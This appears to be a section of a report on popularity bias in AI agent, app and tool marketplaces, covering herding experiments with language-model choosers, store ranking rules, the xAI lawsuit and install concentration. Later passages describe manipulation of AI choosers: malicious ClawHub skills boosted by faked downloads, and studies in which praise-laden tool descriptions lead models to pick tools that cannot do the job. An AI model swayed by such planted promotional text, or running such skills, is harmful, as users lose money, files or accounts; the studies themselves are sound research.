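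Van de Rijt also ran a new experiment in which 5,068 people chose between pairs of items such as pictures, songs and policy ideas. In each of seven pairs, the counts began with a false lead of about 93% for the option that people liked less. The first 100 people chose the less-liked option about half the time. By the end, the better-liked option had a majority in all seven pairs.

Some markets don't give the better option this chance. In a variant with 550 people, each person saw only the options that two randomly chosen predecessors had picked. When both had picked the same one, the software recorded that choice automatically. In two of the seven pairs, the worse option became locked in because fewer and fewer people saw the better one. Van de Rijt concludes that when inferior things stay popular, restricted access is a more likely cause than a human urge to follow the crowd.

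This matters more for agents than for songs. A store with thousands of agents shows most users only a handful. If it picks them by popularity, it resembles the variant more than the main experiment. Van de Rijt also set aside cases where popularity makes an option more valuable. A popular assistant earns money its company can spend improving it, so an early lead may become a real difference in quality.

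People can also lock in to the worse option when access isn't restricted, if the options are close. *The marginal majority effect* (2024) found that this can happen when a bare majority sways later choosers more than the difference in quality does. When the majority swayed them less, groups corrected themselves. For example, suppose 52% of people would choose assistant B on their own, but seeing A slightly ahead makes people 5 percentage points more likely to pick A. Then 53% pick A, and A stays ahead.

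Locking in on an assistant that people like almost as much as its rival can still be harmful, because choosers can only respond to differences they notice. If A misses cheap fares and travellers can't tell, A and B are nearly equal in the model's sense, however much they differ in endorsed value.

### Thirteen populations of AI choosers

AI models increasingly do the choosing, and they may respond to popularity differently than people do. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Music Lab with 168,480 AI choosers in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. Each chooser was a language model given a short persona with an age, gender, country and taste in music. The choosers used no tools and never talked to one another.

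The 48 songs were new, and the choosers saw only titles and lyrics. Each one picked four titles from the list, read those lyrics, and said yes or no to recommending each song. There were three conditions:

- **Independent:** titles in random order, with no counts (1,440 choosers).
- **Weak influence:** titles in random order, with the number of earlier recommendations beside each (eight worlds of 720 choosers).
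- **Strong influence:** the same counts, with the most recommended songs at the top (eight worlds of 720).

Hashemi and colleagues repeated all of this with 13 models, one at a time. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano. The other eight were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-Next 80B and three sizes of Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B).

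To measure how far the recommendations moved away from independent judgment, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{p_i^{\text{ind}}}$$

where $p_i$ is song $i$'s share of recommendations in a world and $p_i^{\text{ind}}$ is its share in the independent condition. It is zero when the two sets of shares match. If two songs would split the recommendations evenly but one ends up with 90%, it is 0.37.

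Averaged over the models, divergence was about nine times the human figure from Music Lab under weak influence and four times under strong influence. But with the ordered list, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people had, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much as people.

The first 30 choosers had a lot of influence. The table shows how strongly later popularity in each world correlated with their choices and with the songs' appeal in the independent condition.

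| Choosers | First 30, weak influence | Appeal, weak influence | First 30, strong influence | Appeal, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning models (average of 5) | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Other models (average of 8) | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.34 |

When people saw counts but no ranking, appeal predicted success much better than the first 30 choosers did. For 12 of the 13 models in that condition, the first 30 choosers were the better predictor, and with the ordered list this was true of all 13. In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B with the ordered list, the first 30 choosers predicted the rest almost perfectly (0.998) and appeal hardly at all (0.118).

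The first 30 share the model's tastes, so a high correlation with their choices isn't always a sign of herding. For Gemini 3 Flash with the ordered list, the two correlations were 0.86 and 0.83, so the songs chosen early were mostly the appealing ones. The gap between the correlations is a better sign of herding, and with the ordered list it averaged 0.19 for the reasoning models and 0.60 for the others.

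Hashemi and colleagues then applied van de Rijt's test for recovery. Human choices had moved back towards independent taste in 15 of 16 worlds, but the AI choosers moved in either direction, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. For a model like Gemini 3 Flash, this may just mean there was little to correct. For Gemma 3 4B, it means that 690 later choosers did not undo what 30 earlier ones had started. That suggests a $g$ of about 1 or more, though the researchers did not estimate $g$, and choices might still have recovered in a longer run.

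More capable models herded less. Hashemi and colleagues compared divergence with each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of tests on which Gemma 3 4B scored 1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 48. The rank correlation was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the second result fell just short of statistical significance. Thirteen models are too few to separate the effect of capability from the effects of reasoning, size or training. But the best models available in late 2026 are more capable than any of these, and Hashemi and colleagues expect susceptibility on simple tasks to keep falling. A company that gives routine choices to a small, cheap model would benefit little from this improvement.

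The effect remained after two changes to the set-up. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7, which makes answers less random, slightly increased the eight non-reasoning models' average divergence from 1.62 to 1.75. Letting every model read 12 songs instead of four reduced the average divergence across all 13 models from 1.19 to 0.75.

The comparison with people is weaker than the comparison among models. Music Lab's participants heard real songs by unknown bands, while the AI choosers read lyrics that a music generator had produced. People could sample as many songs as they wanted, and in the first experiment they saw a grid instead of a list. Each human experiment also had its own independent group, while the two AI conditions shared one. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a rough benchmark and say a matched experiment with people is needed.

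The change of task may matter most. People downloaded songs for themselves, but the models had to decide whether to recommend songs "to others", and what others have liked is a reasonable guide to what others will like. But people were also much more drawn to the top of a list than most of the models were, even when the order was random. Some of the human herding in the second experiment was therefore probably a response to position, so the comparison may understate how much more sensitive the models were to the counts themselves.

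The choosers in each world also all ran on the same model. Real agents come from several developers, but nearly all the leading ones use the same three model families, so their errors may be less independent than one would expect from the number of agents.

### A newcomer in a concentrated market

Cumulative advantage can arise even when users don't see what others chose. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, users saw only the answers they themselves received, so going back to a model that had answered well left them fewer chances to learn about other models.

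Halfway through each of two runs, Kim and colleagues added a seventh model to a market of six. They measured the markets' concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which economists calculate by squaring each option's percentage share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and six equal competitors score about 1,667. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal competitors that would produce the same score.

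| | Looser market | Concentrated market |
|---|---|---|
| HHI before entry | 1,941 (like 5.2 equal competitors) | 3,177 (like 3.1) |
| Newcomer | Qwen3 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| Share implied by its test score | 28.9% | 13.2% |
| Share it received | 36.0% | 12.0% |
| HHI after entry | 2,430 | 3,789 |

Kim and colleagues suggest that a concentrated market makes it hard for a newcomer to get the share its quality implies. The evidence for this is weak. Ten users made 500 requests between them in each half of a run, so DeepSeek V3.2's shortfall of 1.2 percentage points is only six requests. The newcomers also differed in quality. DeepSeek V3.2's test score was in the middle of the seven models (27.6), whereas Qwen3's was by far the highest (60.2), so Qwen3 would be expected to exceed a proportional share in either market.

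Both runs ended with the same seven models, so a more telling comparison is between each newcomer's share when it arrived late and its share in the other run, where it was present from the start. DeepSeek V3.2 got 11.6% when present from the start, almost the same as when it arrived late. Qwen3 got 57.8% when present from the start and 36.0% as a latecomer. Arriving late seems to have reduced the best model's requests by more than a third, although it entered the looser market. Some of that loss may have been temporary, because users were still discovering Qwen3 when the run ended. It could also be partly chance, since there was only one run of each kind. A better test would be to send the same newcomer into both markets repeatedly, and Kim and colleagues have released the software to do this.

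### Popularity as information

Popularity can also help people choose well. A traveller who knows nothing else about two assistants is usually right to prefer the one with more users. Van de Rijt suggests that Music Lab's worlds recovered because listeners used popularity in this way. Nobody could listen to all 48 songs, and early participants chose almost blindly, so many missed the best ones. Later participants could start with songs that others had liked, so they found better music, and their downloads made the counts more accurate for the next person. Hiding the counts would have reduced the effect of bad luck, but it would also have withheld some useful information from listeners.

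An assistant's popularity is better evidence of its quality when more people chose for themselves. Suppose one of two assistants, A and B, is better, each is equally likely to be the better one, and anyone who tries both picks the better one 60% of the time. If ten travellers each try both and seven pick A, the odds that A is better are (0.6/0.4)⁷⁻³, or about 5 to 1, which is a probability of 84%. If instead one traveller tries both and picks A, and nine others copy that choice, A has ten users rather than seven, but the probability that it is better is only 60%.

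Popularity bias is the extra exposure or choice an option gets because it is already popular, beyond what its quality justifies. The nine copied choices are an example if others count them as separate opinions. The count doesn't distinguish copied choices from independent ones. An operator could check for copying by occasionally asking users to choose without seeing counts or rankings, as the independent group did in Music Lab, and comparing the results with the chart. If the two agree, the chart mostly conveys information.

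Even then, popularity only carries information about what people would choose for themselves. Travellers who have tried both assistants can tell which is faster, and others can learn this from its popularity. But if none of them has found out about the cheaper seat, popularity carries no information about it, however many users there are.

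## Ranking in app stores, agent stores and tool registries

Real stores rank by more than popularity. When someone searches a phone's app store for "cheap flights", the ranking depends on how well each app matches the words, how often people install it, how users have rated it and, in some stores, whether people keep using it. Editors also pick some apps by hand, developers pay for placement, and the store's owner may have a competing app. A travel assistant can do well on one of these signals and badly on another, so which assistants a store favors depends on how it weights the signals, and operators rarely publish the weights.

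### How Apple trains its search ranking

*Scaling Search Relevance* (Christakopoulou, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how a working app store ranks its search results. The researchers all work at Apple, and their software ranks results in the App Store. They train it on two kinds of relevance. Behavioural relevance is how likely people are to click on or download an app after a given search, and the training examples come from Apple's search logs. Textual relevance is how well an app fits the meaning of the search, and the examples are pairs of searches and apps graded by human judges.

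The engineers set the balance by mixing the two kinds of example in different proportions, such as 90–10 or 50–50. In effect, the software learns to minimise

$$L = w\,L_{\text{behaviour}} + (1-w)\,L_{\text{text}}$$

where each $L$ on the right measures the ranking's errors on one kind of example, and $w$ is the share of behavioural examples in the mix. If $w$ is close to 1, the store promotes whatever people downloaded after similar searches, which is hard on a new assistant with no history. Apple has not disclosed the value it uses.

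Human judges are slow and expensive, so Christakopoulou and colleagues trained a small language model on the judges' past grades and used it to produce millions more. On grades it had not seen, the model scored 0.80 for agreement, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.38 for a model ten times larger without this training. They then used the new grades along with the existing data to rank apps, and tested the ranking on live traffic worldwide. The share of search sessions that ended in a download rose by 0.24% in relative terms, which would be, for example, a rise from 50% to 50.12%. Rare searches improved most, because the logs contain few clicks to learn from for those searches.

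This should help a new, specialised agent, such as one that books step-free hotels. However, both the logs and the live test count a download as a success, so an app that attracts downloads with a good icon and screenshots succeeds even if the traveller deletes it the next day. The logs may also reflect position bias, the tendency to choose an option because of its place in a list. Unless engineers correct for this, a ranking trained on clicks learns partly from the effects of earlier rankings.

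### What Apple and Google tell developers

Apple's *App Store search*, a guide for developers, lists two groups of ranking factors, which are text matches with an app's title, subtitle, keywords and main category, and user behaviour, including downloads, ratings and reviews. Apple's *Learn more about search results and ranking* adds the launch date, without explaining whether being new helps or hurts. It also describes the suggestions that appear before a user types anything. Apple picks these based on what people search for, but only from a pool its editors have chosen, so an assistant outside that pool cannot appear there.

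Google says that how much each ranking factor counts depends on where in the Play store someone is looking. Popularity counts heavily in the top charts, as relevance does in search. If someone types the name of an app, the store tries to return that app. For a broad search such as "photo editing", where many apps are relevant, it may also consider their quality and how people have responded to the results. Popularity therefore probably has the most effect on what the store shows to people who have not yet decided what they want.

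Google also prefers apps with broad appeal, and may show a narrower one prominently only when it is confident that the user wants that kind of app. An assistant for wheelchair users could rank well in a specific search but rarely appear to people who are browsing. Google's editors look for novelty, design and usefulness, and for some promotional campaigns they may also consider how much money an app could make.

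Google says in its guide for users that it favours apps that people "continue to enjoy after installation". Apple's guides do not mention use after installation, although their lists of factors are open-ended. Continued use is probably closer to endorsed value than downloads are, though ranking by it would still undervalue an assistant that people need only once a year.

Neither Apple nor Google publishes its ranking weights, and the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, has accepted voluntary commitments from both instead of requiring them to. The commitments took effect on 1 April 2026. Apple's *Commitments Concerning App Certainty and Developer Requests for Interoperability* (2026) promises about a week's notice of major changes to the inputs of its search ranking in the UK. Apple will also tell the regulator, in confidence, what the ranking is designed to achieve and what data it is trained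 on. PPC Land's *UK watchdog lets Apple and Google write their own rulebook* reports that both companies declined to disclose the weights themselves. Secrecy makes a ranking harder to game, but it also prevents developers and researchers from checking what the ranking rewards.

### Paid places and the owner's own apps

Developers can buy a place above apps that the store would otherwise rank higher. Apple and Google both label these places as advertisements. Neither company explains in its guides whether downloads from advertisements count towards the unpaid ranking. If they do, a developer can buy an early lead, and the app's popularity may then raise its ranking further.

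Apple's ad auction considers both relevance and the bid, but it is unclear how much relevance counts. PPC Land's *Apple Ads auction exposed* reported on a researcher named Rhodes, who collected 627 ad placements for 132 search terms in the UK. Rhodes had a language model score from 0 to 100 how well each app met the need behind the search, then compared the scores with the order in which the ads appeared. The article reported that the bid outweighed relevance in 44% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret because the bids are private. An ad that ranks above a more relevant one may have had a higher bid, or Apple may have judged relevance differently from Rhodes's model.

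A store owner can also favour its own products without labelling them as promoted. Apple has promised the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that its search will not prefer Apple's apps, and that the people who grade search results will work independently of the teams that make those apps. According to the CMA, Google also committed to ranking apps in a fair, objective and transparent way. Apple's first annual statement on its search is due by the end of March 2027, and the most useful evidence will go to the CMA in confidence, so outsiders have little means of testing Apple's promise for now.

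A store owner that keeps a promise about search results can still give an agent other advantages. For example, a phone maker can build an assistant into the operating system, so people can use it without visiting a store.

### xAI's suit against Apple and OpenAI

The best-known legal dispute over the placement of AI apps involves both store rankings and the operating system. Apple had built ChatGPT into Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant. In August 2025, Elon Musk accused Apple of making it impossible for any of OpenAI's competitors to reach the top of the App Store's chart. On 25 August, two of his companies, X Corp., which runs the social network X, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. X Corp. and xAI's *Complaint* (2025) describes the case as "a tale of two monopolists joining forces".

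According to TechRepublic's *Musk's X and xAI Sue Apple and OpenAI*, X and xAI alleged that Apple had pushed competing chatbots down its rankings and delayed its reviews of their apps. They claimed that this had reduced downloads of their apps in Texas (SiliconANGLE, 2025). They also objected that ChatGPT was the only chatbot built into Siri, which gave OpenAI prompts from hundreds of millions of iPhones. They blamed Apple and OpenAI for Grok's failure to win more than a few percent of the chatbot market.

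The claim about the top of the chart was the weakest. BGR's *Judge Rules xAI's Lawsuit Against Apple Can Continue* called it bizarre, because the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had reached first place in January 2025. heise's *Competition at the top of the charts* noted that Google's Gemini later displaced ChatGPT.

The complaint about editorial picks was harder to dismiss. MacRumors' *Elon Musk Sues Apple and OpenAI Over Alleged App Store Conspiracy* (2025) reported that X and Grok ranked high in the charts but were missing from "Must-Have Apps", a list that Apple's editors choose. The editors may have included ChatGPT and left out Grok because of favouritism or an honest judgement about quality. But Grok's high ranking counts against the claim that Apple suppressed it in the charts.

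Apple replied that its store relies on algorithmic recommendations and curated lists. Apple and OpenAI argued that no agreement prevented Apple from adding other chatbots to Siri, according to MacRumors' *Apple and OpenAI Must Face xAI Lawsuit Over Siri Integration* (2025). Google's chief executive had already confirmed talks with Apple about Gemini. Still, a non-exclusive deal can have the same effect as an exclusive one while only one company has such a deal.

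The case then went as follows.

- **13 November 2025.** Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the suit and gave no reasons, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025).
- **14 September 2026.** X Corp. and SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, asked the court to drop their claims against Apple. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026) reported that the filing gave no reason.
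- **Later in September.** OpenAI demanded to see the settlement with Apple, arguing that its terms might undermine the remaining claims. The judge ordered the parties to show it to him in private, according to Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*. He then ruled that OpenAI could not see it because it was not relevant to the case against OpenAI, as Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reported.

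xAI's claims against OpenAI continue, but the accusations about rankings were mainly about Apple's conduct, and no court has decided whether they were true. Constantin (2026), in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*, stresses that a voluntary dismissal is not a finding. A proper test would compare each chatbot's place in search results with its downloads and ratings, before and after Apple's deal with OpenAI. Apple has the records needed, but the settlement makes them less likely to come out in court.

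### OpenAI's stores and the business marketplaces

OpenAI runs stores too, but has disclosed less about their ranking than Apple or Google have. It opened the GPT Store in January 2024 for customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, after users had already made over three million of them. The store had weekly featured picks and leaderboards of popular GPTs in categories such as writing and programming, but OpenAI did not publish a formula for either.

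OpenAI has also given only general hints about how ChatGPT chooses which apps to suggest during a conversation. The user may see only the top-ranked app, so ranking second could be worth very little. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI Agents at the App Store Gates* that OpenAI introduced a review process for developers' plugins in September 2026.

An app must pass review before a store can rank it. Miller (2026), in *There's an AI app store waiting to happen*, recounts submitting a plugin for a personal assistant called Penny. OpenAI deleted the company's account without explanation, and did the same after a second attempt. Anthropic, which has a directory for Claude, had not replied after more than six weeks. Miller has a product to promote, and one developer's experience cannot show how common such problems are. Apple, by comparison, has promised the UK regulator that it will aim to decide on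 90% of submissions within 24 hours, explain rejections and hear appeals.

OpenAI also launched a marketplace for businesses in September 2026, with more than 30 partners, including Adobe, Salesforce and ServiceNow. OpenAI does not appear to have published a ranking rule for it. How customers pay may matter more than rank. Parekh reports that customers can use part of the money they have committed to spend with OpenAI on approved partners' software. For a company that has committed more than it needs, an approved agent is almost free, while an unlisted competitor would have to be paid for out of a new budget.

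Shopify, whose store sells add-ons to online merchants, has been more open about the direction of its ranking, though not about the details. In *Increasing search relevance with behavioral data* (2023), Shopify announced that its search would give more weight to what merchants do after they search. The change was meant to make keyword stuffing, or filling a description with popular search terms, less useful to developers. Shopify also described a mechanism that ranks smaller apps higher when they are gaining traction, especially if their quality is high. This mechanism is meant to counter cumulative advantage, but Shopify has not reported how well it works.

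### Paying builders by use

A store can also pay the builders of popular agents. When OpenAI opened the GPT Store, it said it would pay US builders according to how much people used their GPTs. It began testing payments with a small group that spring, but the test does not appear to have grown into a general programme. Parekh reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced no billing or revenue-sharing system comparable to those of the older app stores.

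Payment by use would have strengthened the effect of a high rank and changed which improvements were worth making. If a store paid one cent per message, a travel assistant that needed 40 messages to plan a trip would earn 40 cents, while one that needed six would earn 6 cents for the same result.

A commission on completed bookings would remove the incentive to waste the traveller's time, but it would reward the assistant for booking more expensive seats. At 5%, the assistant would earn €12 on the €240 seat and only €9.50 on the €190 one. A flat fee per booking would avoid both problems, but the assistant would have little financial reason to keep searching after the first acceptable fare.

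### Who gets the installs

Tool use seems to be very concentrated, at least among tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside software. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* counted 78,140 servers on 5 December 2026, nearly all from the official MCP registry. For about a third, it could measure how often people or programs had downloaded the associated software package in the previous 30 days.

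| Listings | Number | Installs in 30 days | Share of measured installs | Average per listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most installed | 10 | 64.4 million | 65% | 6.4 million |
| Next 190 | 190 | 19.7 million | 20% | 104,000 |
| All others with a count | 24,606 | 14.9 million | 15% | 608 |
| No count available | 53,334 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The top 200 listings therefore held 85% of measured installs. The catalogue looks much less concentrated on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, where it scores about 640, the same as a market with 16 equal competitors. Neither figure is a good measure of competition, because the listings do different jobs. Storybook, which ranks first with 15.1 million installs, helps programmers build user interfaces, so it doesn't compete with a flight search tool. A better measure would be the leading flight tool's share of installs among flight tools.

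The install counts are also poor evidence of use. AgentMarketIndex warns that each count is for the package a listing names, which people may install for reasons unrelated to MCP. Two of the top ten, "color-space" and "e2e", are general-purpose components that other software needs, and together they account for 6.9 million installs. Without them, the next two listings would move into the top ten, and the top ten's share would still be about 65%. Those two listings, both for Amazon's cloud services, have the same count (1,289,880), presumably because they name the same package and the index counts its downloads twice.

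Even a correct download count would not show how much the software is used. Automated systems often download a package again each time they test a program, so one company can look like thousands of users. Counts can also miss use, because some servers run on the provider's own computers and agents can call them without anyone installing anything. AgentMarketIndex therefore treats usage of the 53,334 listings without a count as unknown rather than zero.

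Calls per listing, successful calls and repeat use would all be better measures, but according to AgentMarketIndex, no MCP registry publishes usage, buyers or revenue. Without such data, the 85% figure is a rough sign that a few packages dominate installation. It doesn't show that agents rely on those packages to the same degree, or that the packages are the best tools.

### Inflated downloads on OpenClaw's marketplace

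A weak measure does more damage when a store ranks by it, as happened on ClawHub. ClawHub is a marketplace of skills for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on people's own computers. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with code, that teaches an agent to do a particular job. In early 2026 almost anyone could publish a skill, and a high download count made it look popular and trustworthy.

The download count was easy to inflate. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly demonstrated this by publishing a harmless skill and artificially raising its downloads until it ranked at the top. Real developers then installed it. Other people had uploaded skills designed to steal from users, and harmful listings ranked high too.

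Fake downloads gave a skill a high rank, the rank attracted real users, and their downloads made the false count look more plausible. Once installed, the skill could use any access its user had given the agent, including access to files and accounts.

In the example of two identical agents with one user each, suppose each newcomer chooses in proportion to current users. Nine false downloads then raise one agent's expected share of newcomers from 50% to 10/11, or 91%. If both agents already have 100 users, the same nine downloads raise it only to 109/209, or 52%. Young marketplaces therefore take the fewest false downloads to manipulate, and they also tend to have the fewest staff checking for manipulation.

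OpenClaw's developers later added automatic scanning for malicious software. Scanning can catch a harmful skill at any rank, but it would still pass a useless skill with fake downloads. Counting only downloads from established accounts would make faking harder. The number of people who still use a skill a month after downloading it would be even harder to fake, but new skills would have no score for their first month.

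### What a flood of listings does to a high rank

AI coding tools have made apps and skills easier to produce, so stores may receive many more of them without a matching rise in the number of users. That would make a high rank more valuable to developers. Suppose people make 100,000 searches a month for a flight assistant, each search leads to one install, and the first ten results get 60% of the installs. Each of the ten averages 6,000 installs. In a store with 100 flight assistants, the other 90 average 444 each. In a store with 10,000, the rest average about four. A place in the top ten therefore brings about 14 times as many installs as a lower place in the smaller store, and about 1,500 times as many in the larger one. This gives developers in the larger store more reason to improve their assistants, but also to buy advertisements or fake downloads.

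Whether a larger field helps users depends on what the ranking measures. If it measures quality fairly well, a larger field should produce a better top ten, because there are more good assistants to choose from. Manipulation can reverse this. Suppose one developer in a thousand can and will fake enough downloads to beat every honest competitor. A store with 100 listings would have about a 10% chance of containing such a developer, while a store with 10,000 would have about ten, enough to fill the top ten.

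Text relevance offers less protection as a store fills up, because thousands of developers can accurately say that their assistant finds cheap flights. The store then has to rank those assistants by something else, most likely downloads or ratings. Apple advises smaller developers to consider less common search terms, which have less competition. That helps an assistant for step-free hotels more than one whose only advantage is that it searches for longer, since few travellers would type that into a search box. Shopify's lift for apps that are gaining traction could help the second assistant, if the store can tell real traction from the kind O'Reilly manufactured.

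## When an AI model does the choosing

An AI model choosing an assistant for a traveller can read a hundred descriptions in the time a person takes to skim three. It could also look for qualities few travellers would search for, such as an assistant that "keeps looking after the first acceptable fare". But researchers who tested models as choosers in 2025 and 2026 found that wording, position in a list and speed of reply often decided the choice, and that the models sometimes chose an option that could not do the job.

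### From a request to a call

A general assistant asked for a flight to Lisbon may have access to a registry of thousands of tools. The model cannot conveniently read every description, so other software first retrieves a shortlist. A common method turns the request and each description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then keeps the descriptions whose numbers are closest to the request's. The software adds the name, description and input format of each shortlisted tool to the model's prompt, and the model writes a call to one of the tools. If the options are businesses or other agents, the model may write to several and wait for offers.

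| Stage | What happens | What can tilt the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns from text that mentions some services far more than others | Familiarity |
| Retrieval | Software draws up a shortlist | Wording close to the request |
| Reading | The model compares the listings in its prompt | Order, praise, small edits |
| Offers | Other agents or businesses reply | Speed of reply |

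A model can't choose a flight tool that isn't on the shortlist, however good the tool is. Most of the experiments below start with a handful of suitable options already in front of the model, so they don't measure the effect of retrieval on the choice.

### Five services that do the same job

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) sorted real services from an online marketplace into ten groups of five. All five services in a group could do the same job, such as forecasting the weather or identifying a language. Seven models each handled 100 requests per group. Every request ran five times, with the list rotated so that each service came first once.

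With $K$ interchangeable services, an even-handed chooser would give each a share of $1/K$. The researchers measured the distance from that ideal as

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

where $P_i$ is the share of calls that went to service $i$. If one of five services gets 60% of the calls and the others get 10% each, $\delta$ is 0.4, meaning that 40% of the calls would have to move to make the shares equal. The same formula, applied to places in the list instead of services, measures position bias.

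Scores for services ranged from 0.25 (DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp) to 0.37 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and scores for position ranged from 0.17 (Qwen3 235B) to 0.50 (DeepSeek). The two scores are related, which helps explain why DeepSeek had the lowest service score and the highest position score. A model that always calls the same service will call it equally often from every place in a rotated list, so its position score is zero. List order can affect the choice most when no service's description stands out.

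It's hard to credit the models' preferences to good judgement. An unequal split could be justified if some services were faster or more reliable, but the models saw only names, descriptions and input formats, which gave little information about either. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek and the largest Qwen3 also tended to favour the same services, so a provider that one model passes over can't count on another to make up the loss.

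The best predictor of a service's share was how closely its description matched the requests, though seven measured features together explained less than 40% of the variation for any model. Editing descriptions sometimes had a clearer effect. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular services also swapped Gemini's choices in one group, but the same edit changed almost nothing in another.

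Familiarity from training also affects which tools a model chooses. Blankenstein and colleagues further trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million tokens of text that repeatedly mentioned one language-identification service. That service's share of calls rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training and ended at 12.8%, still below the 20% that an equal split would give it. The experiment suggests another route to cumulative advantage. People write more about popular tools, so the next generation of models will be trained on more text about them, while a new tool starts with neither this familiarity nor a ranking.

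The models usually recognised the suitable services but were biased in choosing among them. When a small model listed the services that could handle each request and software picked one at random, GPT-4.1 mini's combined bias score for services and position fell from 0.38 to 0.09. Random choice is fair to providers, but it is no more likely to pick the best service than any other on the list.

### Praise, order and a 300 MB file

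Blankenstein and colleagues compared 50 existing descriptions and found almost no link between promotional words and a service's share, but the descriptions also differed in many other ways. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, wrote pairs of listings that differed in only one respect and found a large effect.

Wang preregistered the main studies, which means fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting data. In each trial, one of two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano or GPT-5.4-mini, read a user's request and two tool listings and had to call exactly one. Each listing had a factual core. To one of them Wang could add a checkable specification ("Forecast grid resolution 9 km") or praise that contained no information. The praise came in four kinds:

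- superlatives ("A world-class weather forecast tool")
- popularity (a remark that many developers like the tool)
- authority ("Vouched for by well-known software architects")
- happy outcomes ("Leave your users delighted")

Every trial ran in both orders to separate the effect of praise from that of position. Adding all four kinds of praise raised a tool's share of picks by 44 percentage points with nano and 43 with mini. A single superlative raised it about as much as a checkable specification did. When the two listings were identical, a tool's share was 72 points higher when it came first than when it came second, or about 86% against 14%.

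Wang also praised tools that couldn't do the job, since misplaced praise matters little when both tools can. If a tool covered the wrong region or language, neither model ever picked it, with or without praise. But when a tool's numerical limit was too small, praise raised the rate at which nano picked it from 16% to 51%, and mini's rate from 0% to 21%. The worst case was a request to handle a 300 MB file, where one tool accepted files up to 5 MB and the other up to 2 GB. Nano chose the 5 MB tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. When the request was to email 120 people and the weaker tool's limit was three, praise misled nano in only 20% of trials. The change of units from MB to GB may have made the file task harder, but six kinds of task are too few to be sure.

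Structured fields reduced these errors. The registry would show a tool's limit in a labelled slot, such as "maximum recipients: 500", instead of in a sentence. Nano picked the capable tool 49% of the time when the prose included praise, 84% with plain prose, and 88% with fields and no praise, so most of the gain came from removing the praise. For mini, the fields alone did nothing, and the improvement came from removing the praise. Someone would still have to check that the fields are true, which Wang did not test.

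The preregistered results cover two small models and lists of two. They are also provisional, because independent raters had not finished checking that the praise contained no factual claims. But after locking the analysis, Wang ran three kinds of task that had been set aside, and the full set of praise still added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. No single kind of praise had a significant effect on those tasks.

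In an earlier exploratory study, Wang tested five models with sales copy that also contained some claims about what the tool could do. All five favoured the listing with sales copy, choosing it between 68% of the time (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 95% (DeepSeek-V3). Claude barely responded to any single kind of praise, and when choosing between two neutral listings, it picked the first only 21% of the time. Paying to be listed first may therefore make Claude less likely to choose a provider's tool. A "Sponsored" label reduced the sales copy's advantage in four of the five models. Warning the model in its instructions that some tools were commercial partners affected only Claude.

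Praise takes little effort to write, so every provider has a reason to add it to their descriptions. If they all do, their shares of selections return to where they began, and the descriptions become less useful to everyone.

### The first offer received

Choosing another agent can involve a conversation, and this brings in a different bias. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which assistant agents shopped for customers and service agents represented restaurants or building contractors. An assistant could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. A customer who wanted certain dishes and, say, outdoor seating had to get all of them for the purchase to be worth anything:

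$$U = V \times F - P$$

Here $V$ is what a fully met request is worth to the customer, $F$ is 1 if everything fits and 0 otherwise, and $P$ is the price. The researchers set $V$ at twice the average price of the items. If the assistant bought the wrong meal, the customer lost the whole price.

When the search results contained three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. Wang's small models chose much less evenly. Qwen3-4B, which is also small, picked the third business in 57% of restaurant searches and 67% of contractor searches.

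The order in which offers arrived mattered far more. Every model tested chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, and in many cases they almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for replying first, though it was 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market (60% against 13.3%). In some tests, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer in every run.

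An agent that takes the first offer overpays if a later one is cheaper. Suppose three travel assistants would offer seats at €190, €215 and €240. If their replies arrived in random order, an agent that took the first would pay €215 on average, €25 more than necessary. In practice, the assistant that finds the €190 seat is likely to reply last because it searched longest, so the agent would usually pay €240. The thorough assistant would lose business because of its longer search, and its developer could respond by making it search less.

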